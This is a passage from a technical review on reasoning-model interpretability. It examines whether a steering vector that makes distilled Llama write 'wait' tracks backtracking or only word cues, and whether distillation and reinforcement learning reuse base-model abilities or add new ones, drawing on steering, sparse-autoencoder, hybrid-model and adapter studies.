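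These results support the view that many signals, some inherited and some new, affect when the distilled Llama writes "wait", but they don't show which of these signals make up the base-derived vector. Troitskii and colleagues measured each feature's effect at the last token before the word, where features that simply promote "wait" will rank high. Ward and colleagues took their activations five layers earlier and about a dozen tokens further back, and nobody has yet decomposed their vector into crosscoder features.

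*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reports a similar result for another pair, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its R1-distilled version. An adapter is a set of sparse features trained to reproduce what finetuning changed in the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process tokens one at a time. Only about 8% of the adapter features had examples directly related to reasoning behaviours, and hesitation words such as "wait" traced back to about 2.4% of them, which is still a group of features rather than a single one.

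### Does it track words in the text?

A direction can also appear to represent a reasoning step when it only detects words that tend to accompany that step. The logit lens can't rule this out, because it shows which words a vector promotes in the output, not which words in the text it responds to. Taking activations from before "Wait" excludes that "Wait", but the direction could still be responding to an earlier "Wait" in the same trace, or to words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" in the window itself.

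*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that this happens often with sparse-autoencoder features. In each of 22 set-ups, Ma and colleagues picked the 100 features that best separated reasoning traces from ordinary web text. When they inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature into ordinary text, between 45% and 90% of the features became noticeably more active. At layer 19 of the distilled Llama, 77 of the 100 features selected using mathematics traces reacted to the inserted words, as did 59 of the 100 selected using more general traces.

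For 248 features that did not react, Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched for counterexamples, meaning ordinary text that activated the feature and paraphrased reasoning that did not. None of the 248 passed this test. Many activated on stock phrases such as "Let's break down". The test was strict, since a feature had to stay inactive on reasoning-like phrases in other text and stay active when the reasoning was reworded.

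Ma and colleagues trace the problem partly to the penalty that keeps the features sparse. In their simplified model, a reasoning activation is $h = c\,u + b\,g$, where $u$ is a fixed cue such as the word "wait", and $g$ is a random component spread over $n$ dimensions that stands for the many ways of carrying out the same reasoning. With a sparsity penalty $\lambda$, the share of the varied component that survives is at most

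$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-r^2/2}}{r}, \qquad r = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

If $\lambda$ is half of $b$, the limit is about 48% for 16 dimensions and 1.4% for 100. The cue is much easier to keep, so the autoencoder tends to learn it.

This proof does not apply to the vector from Llama, because a difference of means involves no sparsity penalty. But in the same simplified model, taking a mean also leaves only the cue, because the varied component averages to zero. Averaging keeps whatever is constant across the examples, which may be a concept or a word.

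Ward and colleagues' choice of comparison is a better reason to think the vector is less exposed. Ma and colleagues compared reasoning with web text, and the two differ in many phrases. Ward and colleagues compared some windows of a reasoning trace with all windows of such traces, so the general style of reasoning largely cancels out. Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to single features, leaving open the possibility that information about reasoning is mixed with cues or distributed over many features. A vector that combines several signals could carry information in either form. A simple check would be to insert hedging words into plain text and measure the projection onto $v$, but Ward and colleagues report no such test.

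### Is it a reaction to disturbed activations?

The remaining possibility is that the direction has no special meaning, and that the reasoning model writes "Wait" when something disturbs its activations. This would explain why random noise also raised the share of "Wait". It could also explain the difference between the two models. Training on R1's traces may have taught the distilled Llama to stop and reconsider when its reasoning goes wrong, which the base model never learned to do. The same disturbance would then produce "Wait" only in the distilled model.

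Some models do correct themselves under irrelevant steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked chat models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards an unrelated one. In their example, Llama-3.3-70B is explaining probability while being steered towards body positions. It starts to describe standing and sitting, writes "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returns to the question. The model restarted in 7.4% of steered responses and improved its answer in 3.8%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials.

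The chat version of Llama-3.1-8B restarted and improved in less than 1% of cases. McKenzie and colleagues then finetuned this model on artificial examples of self-correction. It restarted more often under steering, but the proportion of restarts that helped stayed the same. Finetuning can therefore make a model of this size more likely to interrupt itself under an arbitrary disturbance. The disturbance reading depends on this having happened in the distilled Llama.

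The model can restart in response to off-topic text alone, without detecting the disturbance in its activations. McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered 70B model the openings of its own derailed responses, and it restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering. Some of the distilled Llama's extra backtracking may likewise be a sensible response to errors that the steering introduced. In the strongly steered attempt to factor 1011, the model writes that the number is divisible by 3 "because 1+0+1", which is a faulty digit sum, and soon afterwards writes "Hmm, wait".

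The size of the effect counts against all this. The backtracking vector had a much larger effect than noise or any of the other four interventions. Noise is a lenient comparison, because a random vector in 4,096 dimensions lies mostly along directions the model hardly uses. The deduction and initializing vectors are fairer comparisons, and they also had much less effect.

The effect of steering also varied with the token offset used to derive the vector. At magnitude 10, the vector from 12 tokens before backtracking produced 34.0% keywords, compared with 14.6% for the one from 20 tokens before and 11.5% for the one from the start of the backtracking sentence. A general reaction to disturbance should not depend so heavily on which tokens the vector came from. Such a reaction may well explain the small rise under noise and some of the rise under steering, but the vector's direction clearly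 matters.

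## Does finetuning reuse what the base model has, or add something new?

According to Ward and colleagues, finetuning "repurposes" something the base model already has. This could mean any of three claims, each stronger than the last:

- representation: the base model's activations carry a signal relevant to backtracking
- ability: the base model can backtrack under suitable conditions, even if it rarely does
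- timing: the base model can already backtrack, and finetuning mainly teaches it when to do so

The July 2025 experiment supports only the claim about representation, since neither vector made Llama-3.1-8B itself write the keywords. Ward and colleagues go further and suggest that base models may have "latent reasoning capabilities", but in their limitations they describe the result more precisely, as an existence proof for "latent reasoning-related representations". Evidence for ability and timing has to come from other experiments.

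### Can base models already backtrack?

Some base models can already reflect a little. In *From Emergence to Control*, Xudong Zhu and three colleagues at Ohio State University gave the 500 problems of MATH500 to Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has had no reasoning finetuning. Three of its responses, or about 0.6%, contained one of their 17 reflection terms. For instance, in a problem about a sequence of integers, the model begins step 8 with "Reconsider".

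Zhu and colleagues then took reasoning traces from the distilled 1.5B Qwen model, cut them off just before a "wait", and had Qwen2.5-1.5B continue the text. It now reflected in 18.6% of cases, whereas the distilled model reflects in nearly 100% of its own responses.

The rise to 18.6% shows that Qwen2.5-1.5B can produce the behaviour when the preceding text prompts it. But the test makes this easy, because the text is cut exactly where another model began to reconsider. The text is also in R1's chatty style, which may make "wait" more likely whether or not Qwen2.5-1.5B has detected a problem.

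Shah, Rushton and colleagues gave base models even more help in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025). They supplied reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, followed by "Wait,", so they, not the model, chose when to reconsider. A pretrained model could then continue with "I think I got it wrong" and correct itself. They observed such reflection throughout pretraining.

Larger base models sometimes need no such help. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, on 500 mathematics questions. With R1's prompt format, the base model already wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" in some of its answers. Reinforcement learning made such passages more frequent in R1-Zero but did not introduce them.

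These results conflict only partly with the zero that Ward and colleagues found in Llama, and one reason is that the studies used different models. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues compared models on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. Before any reasoning training, Qwen-2.5-3B backtracked, verified its work and set subgoals far more often than Llama-3.2-3B. Even the much larger Llama-3.1-70B rarely backtracked. A finding about Qwen may therefore not hold for Llama.

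The measures also differ. Zhu and colleagues counted responses that contained at least one of 17 terms, including "reconsider", while Ward and colleagues counted two words as a share of all words. If 18.6% of responses contained a single "wait" and each response was 500 words long, Ward and colleagues' measure would be about 0.04%, which is too small to see on a graph that also shows values above 50%.

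The interventions are also different. Continuing a borrowed trace gives the model a whole context that calls for reflection, whereas adding a vector at one layer changes a single ingredient. Zhu and colleagues did steer models as well, but with another formula:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, v\,(h \cdot v)$$

This multiplies the part of the activation that lies along $v$ by $1 + \alpha\|v\|^2$. If the activation has no component along $v$, nothing changes. The formula amplifies a signal that is already present, while Ward and colleagues added the same amount at every token. Zhu and colleagues took their vector from the last token before "wait", and it raised accuracy on MATH-500 in models without reasoning finetuning:

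| Model | No intervention | Appending "wait" | Amplified reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.5% | 29.6% | 36.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8% | 46.0% | 56.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.0% | 40.1% | 57.7% |

The last row concerns the instruction-tuned chat assistant, not the base model, so it doesn't directly contradict the zero in Llama. The table also doesn't show that the steered models backtracked. Zhu and colleagues report accuracy and length for these runs, and Llama's responses grew from about 1,600 to 2,900 tokens. Longer reasoning can raise accuracy without backtracking. The researchers also did not compare their vector with an unrelated direction.

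### Does finetuning mainly teach timing?

Venhoff and colleagues, whose earlier vectors came only from reasoning models, tested the claim about timing in October 2025 and revised their paper in July 2026. They built a hybrid in which the base model writes the answer and the reasoning model decides when to steer it. It works in three steps:

1. Find the categories of behaviour. A reasoning model answers 12,102 exam questions. The researchers average its activations over each of the 430,122 sentences and train a sparse autoencoder with very few features on the averages, often about 15. Another language model names each feature from example sentences, giving categories such as "Problem Decomposition" and "Performing Calculations".
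2. Train a vector for each category in the base model. The base model reads solutions written by the reasoning model. Wherever its best guess for the next token is wrong, training adjusts the vector for the current category so that adding it makes the right token more likely. The base model's own weights stay fixed.
3. Combine the two models. As the base model writes, the reasoning model processes the same text. Its most active category determines which vector to add to the base model's activations.

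If the hybrid performs nearly as well as the reasoning model, the base model could evidently carry out the steps and lacked mainly the knowledge of when to use them. Venhoff and colleagues measure this by the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning} - \text{base}}$$

In the first version, Qwen2.5-32B alone solved 63.4% of MATH500, and its hybrid with the reasoning model QwQ-32B solved 84.4%. QwQ-32B itself solved 86.4%, so the hybrid recovered 21.0 points of the 23.0-point gap, or 91%. Combining Llama-3.1-8B with the distilled Llama raised accuracy from 27.8% to only 29.6%, while the distilled Llama itself reached 79.8%. That hybrid recovered 1.8 points of a 52.0-point gap, or 3.5%.

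To find out which parts of the hybrid mattered, Venhoff and colleagues disabled them in turn for the pair with 91% recovery. The hybrid also has a general vector that belongs to no category, and they kept this in every test:

| Version of the hybrid | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 84.4% |
| General vector only | 76.8% |
| Categories chosen at random | 77.8% |
| Random directions in place of the trained vectors | 77.2% |

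Most of the gain in this showcase, 13.4 of the 21 points, came from the general vector alone, which doesn't depend on the kind of reasoning step due. Choosing the right category at the right moment added about seven points, which is evidence that timing matters.

In that version, the reasoning model also influenced what the base model wrote, not just when it was steered. The hybrid tried several steering strengths at each steered position and kept the token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability. In the revised version, a small trained network sets the strength instead.

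The revision covers nine pairs of models, grouped by training method. Four of the reasoning models were trained with reinforcement learning alone, four by distillation from R1, and QwQ-32B with a mixture. Hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for the reinforcement-learning models but only 11% for the distilled ones. The vectors also fit the base model's errors much better when the categories came from models trained only with reinforcement learning.

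For Llama-3.1-8B and the distilled Llama, the pair Ward and colleagues studied, recovery on the three sets of math problems was −3.4%, 1.2% and −5.5%. A negative figure means the hybrid solved fewer problems than the base model alone.

This changed the paper's conclusion. In October 2025, Venhoff and colleagues proposed that reasoning training mainly teaches models when to use abilities they already have, and suggested that distillation might do the same for small models. They now conclude that reinforcement learning works this way, while distillation installs new mechanisms. If so, the distilled Llama is a poor example of a model that only learned when to use existing abilities.

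However, low recovery doesn't prove that the base model lacks the ability. Venhoff and colleagues caution that it may reflect their method. They used one vector per category, and each vector can only shift the activations in a simple way. They also trained the vectors on solutions cut off at 2,048 tokens, and distilled models often write twice that on MATH500, so much of the later checking may be missing from the training data. In the Llama hybrid, the categories that fired most were restating the question and doing arithmetic, so its score is a weak test of backtracking.

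The two groups of models differ in their base models as well as their training method. All four reinforcement-learning models started from Qwen2.5, whereas the distilled group includes Llama and a mathematical version of Qwen. The gap between a base model and its finetuned version can also include knowledge, which a handful of vectors can't supply. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, an automated judge classified 37% of the features that distillation added to a Qwen model as technical content from mathematics, science or code, several times the share related to reasoning behaviour.

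One hybrid gives an example where the claim about timing holds. Qwen2.5-32B, steered with vectors for the reinforcement-learning model Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, was asked to find the largest possible value of a sum of coefficients. It first got 1, wrote that "this seems to be an underestimation", tried specific values and reached the correct answer, 17. The unsteered base model answered wrongly. The keyword metric would have missed the steered model's change of course because it did not write "wait" or "hmm".

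### Why might reinforcement learning and distillation differ?

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses, so if the base model never reconsiders a step, there is no backtracking for the reward to reinforce. Distillation trains the model on a stronger model's text, which can contain steps the base model would never have taken. We should therefore expect reinforcement learning to build mainly on existing abilities, and distillation to add new ones more easily.

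Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about information in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. If a model tries a problem four times and learns only which attempts were correct, the reward carries at most four bits. A worked solution carries far more, but much of that is wording and other detail irrelevant to getting the answer right. Supervised training gives the model no signal for telling relevant from irrelevant detail, so it has to absorb both.

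One experiment tested this by restricting how much of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could change. With 13 trainable numbers, or 26 bytes, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 76% to 91%. Supervised finetuning with the same 13 numbers reached 83%. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised finetuning reached 84%. Supervised finetuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to perform as well as reinforcement learning.

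Twenty-six bytes can hardly contain a new method of reasoning, so the ability must have been in the model already. But some of the improvement may be trivial. In a separate comparison, Morris and colleagues list the same model, before this training, at 88.2% on GSM8K, a figure taken from another paper. This suggests that the starting score depends heavily on prompting and answer format. Results on harder benchmarks are more convincing. Averaged over six benchmarks, including GSM8K, training 13 parameters raised accuracy from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion.

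Steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning also suggest that finetuning reuses abilities the base model already has. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that such vectors can match fully finetuned models on standard mathematics benchmarks. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* that the vector at the last layer acts mostly on the first word of the response, making openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely. A model that begins with "Step" tends to work through the problem in order. Working in order is an existing ability, but a much more ordinary one than noticing a mistake.

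The contrast between the two kinds of training is not absolute. Kou and colleagues cite evidence that prolonged reinforcement learning can extend the set of problems a model solves. They also cite a report that self-verification emerged during reinforcement learning in a model with about a trillion parameters. That report doesn't include how often the base model used words such as "wait", so the behaviour may have existed before reinforcement learning.

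*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports evidence that distillation both reuses and changes the roles of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. About two-thirds of the heads that mattered for the task before distillation still mattered afterwards, but a substantial number of others became active. Switching off selected newly active heads lowered benchmark scores. These heads already existed in the base model, but distillation gave them a new role in these problems.

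### Can a small change teach something new?

Distillation can also work through a small change to the weights. In the same MATS round as the backtracking study, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, finetuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning traces from R1. They left the original weights fixed and added a rank-1 adapter to the matrices in every layer. For a weight matrix $W$ and an input $x$, the adapted output is

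$$W'x = Wx + b\,(a \cdot x)$$

The vector $a$ picks out one direction in the input, and $b$ sets what the adapter adds to the output when that direction is present. The adapter has 448 such pairs and less than 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the model. Even so, it recovered most of the gain from finetuning all the weights:

| Benchmark | Before finetuning | Rank-1 adapter | Full finetuning | Share of gain recovered |
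|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The adapter's small relative size does not show that the model could already reason this way. 0.03% of 32 billion parameters is nearly ten million, about one for each token in the training set and hundreds of thousands of times as many as the 13 in the experiment by Morris and colleagues. An adapter of this size has enough parameters to learn new responses, and one of its components came to activate consistently on "Wait".

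A small change can also create a new behaviour. A doorbell and its button may already be in place, but pressing the button does nothing until one wire connects them. The size of an adapter limits how much finetuning can add, but it can't be used to determine whether finetuning strengthened an old connection or made a new one. The model in this experiment had also been through instruction tuning, so the result is weak evidence of what a base model can do.

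Ward, Riechers and Shai tried to show that the adapter's directions cause particular behaviours by steering with them, but the results were inconclusive. They report anecdotally that steering had no noticeable effect until it exceeded 50 times the normal activation strength, and then the model tended to write "Wait". This is some reason for caution about the Llama experiment, where "Wait" also became common only under fairly strong steering, although the vector's direction clearly mattered there.

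### An old signal can feed a new response

A base model can have the relevant signal and still not backtrack, if nothing in it connects the signal to the behaviour. Let $s$ be the strength of an existing signal along some direction in the residual stream. Suppose finetuning adds a unit that raises the logit of "Wait" by

$$\Delta = g \cdot \max(0,\; s - \theta)$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold and $g$ sets the size of the response. Take $\theta = 2$ and $g = 1$. At an ordinary signal strength of 1, the unit does nothing. If steering raises the strength to 4, the logit of "Wait" rises by 2 and its odds increase about sevenfold. The base model has the same signal but no such unit, so the same steering has no effect on "Wait" through this route. That is the pattern Ward and colleagues found in Llama.

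The best evidence that distillation builds units of this kind comes from the adapters that Nathan Hu, Jake Ward and two colleagues trained for *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*. In each layer, an adapter $T$ makes up the difference between the MLPs of the base and distilled Qwen models:

$$\text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{distilled}}(x)$$

Every feature in $T$ represents computation that distillation added, but the input $x$ may contain old information, new information or both. To see which inputs mattered, Hu and colleagues traced the causes of a "Wait" in a problem about number bases. The adapted model had just reached the correct answer, 70, and its most likely next token was "Wait".

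The largest contributions came from added features that promote hesitation words. These features depended on very few other added features. Most of their input came from the text's tokens through the base model's MLPs, and some came from added features that respond to formatting tokens in the prompt. So finetuning added a new response to largely existing signals. The trace showed no meaningful contribution from the number 70 and no added features for checking the answer or for uncertainty. Other instances of "Wait" gave similar results.

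Hu and colleagues then removed the two groups of features, 5,623 in all. "Wait" fell from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens, and responses shrank by more than half. The drop in "Wait" is unsurprising because they had selected most of these features for promoting hesitation words. Adding the features to a model that lacked them is a more informative test. They used a hybrid, the distilled model with the base model's MLPs, that almost never wrote "wait". Adding the formatting features alone produced 0.2 uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens and adding the hesitation features alone produced 1.5, but adding both produced 8.2. Adding 50,000 random features had a smaller effect.

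Removing the features left accuracy unchanged on three of four benchmarks, but on AIME 2025 it fell from 26% to 20%. So most of this model's gains from distillation don't depend on the newly learned hesitation.

The idea that finetuning connects an existing signal to a new response also explains most of the other results. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which reconsiders in 0.6% of its responses, may already have a weak version of this connection. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a weak connection because it sometimes produces backtracking that can be rewarded. Distillation can build the connection where the base model has none, as the zero in Llama suggests. Finetuning would then both reuse a representation and teach a new behaviour.

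The fit does not prove that Llama works this way. The model that Hu and colleagues traced kept the distilled version's attention layers, so finetuning may have altered some of the signals before they reached the new features. Nobody has traced the layer-10 direction in the distilled Llama to the units that respond to it.
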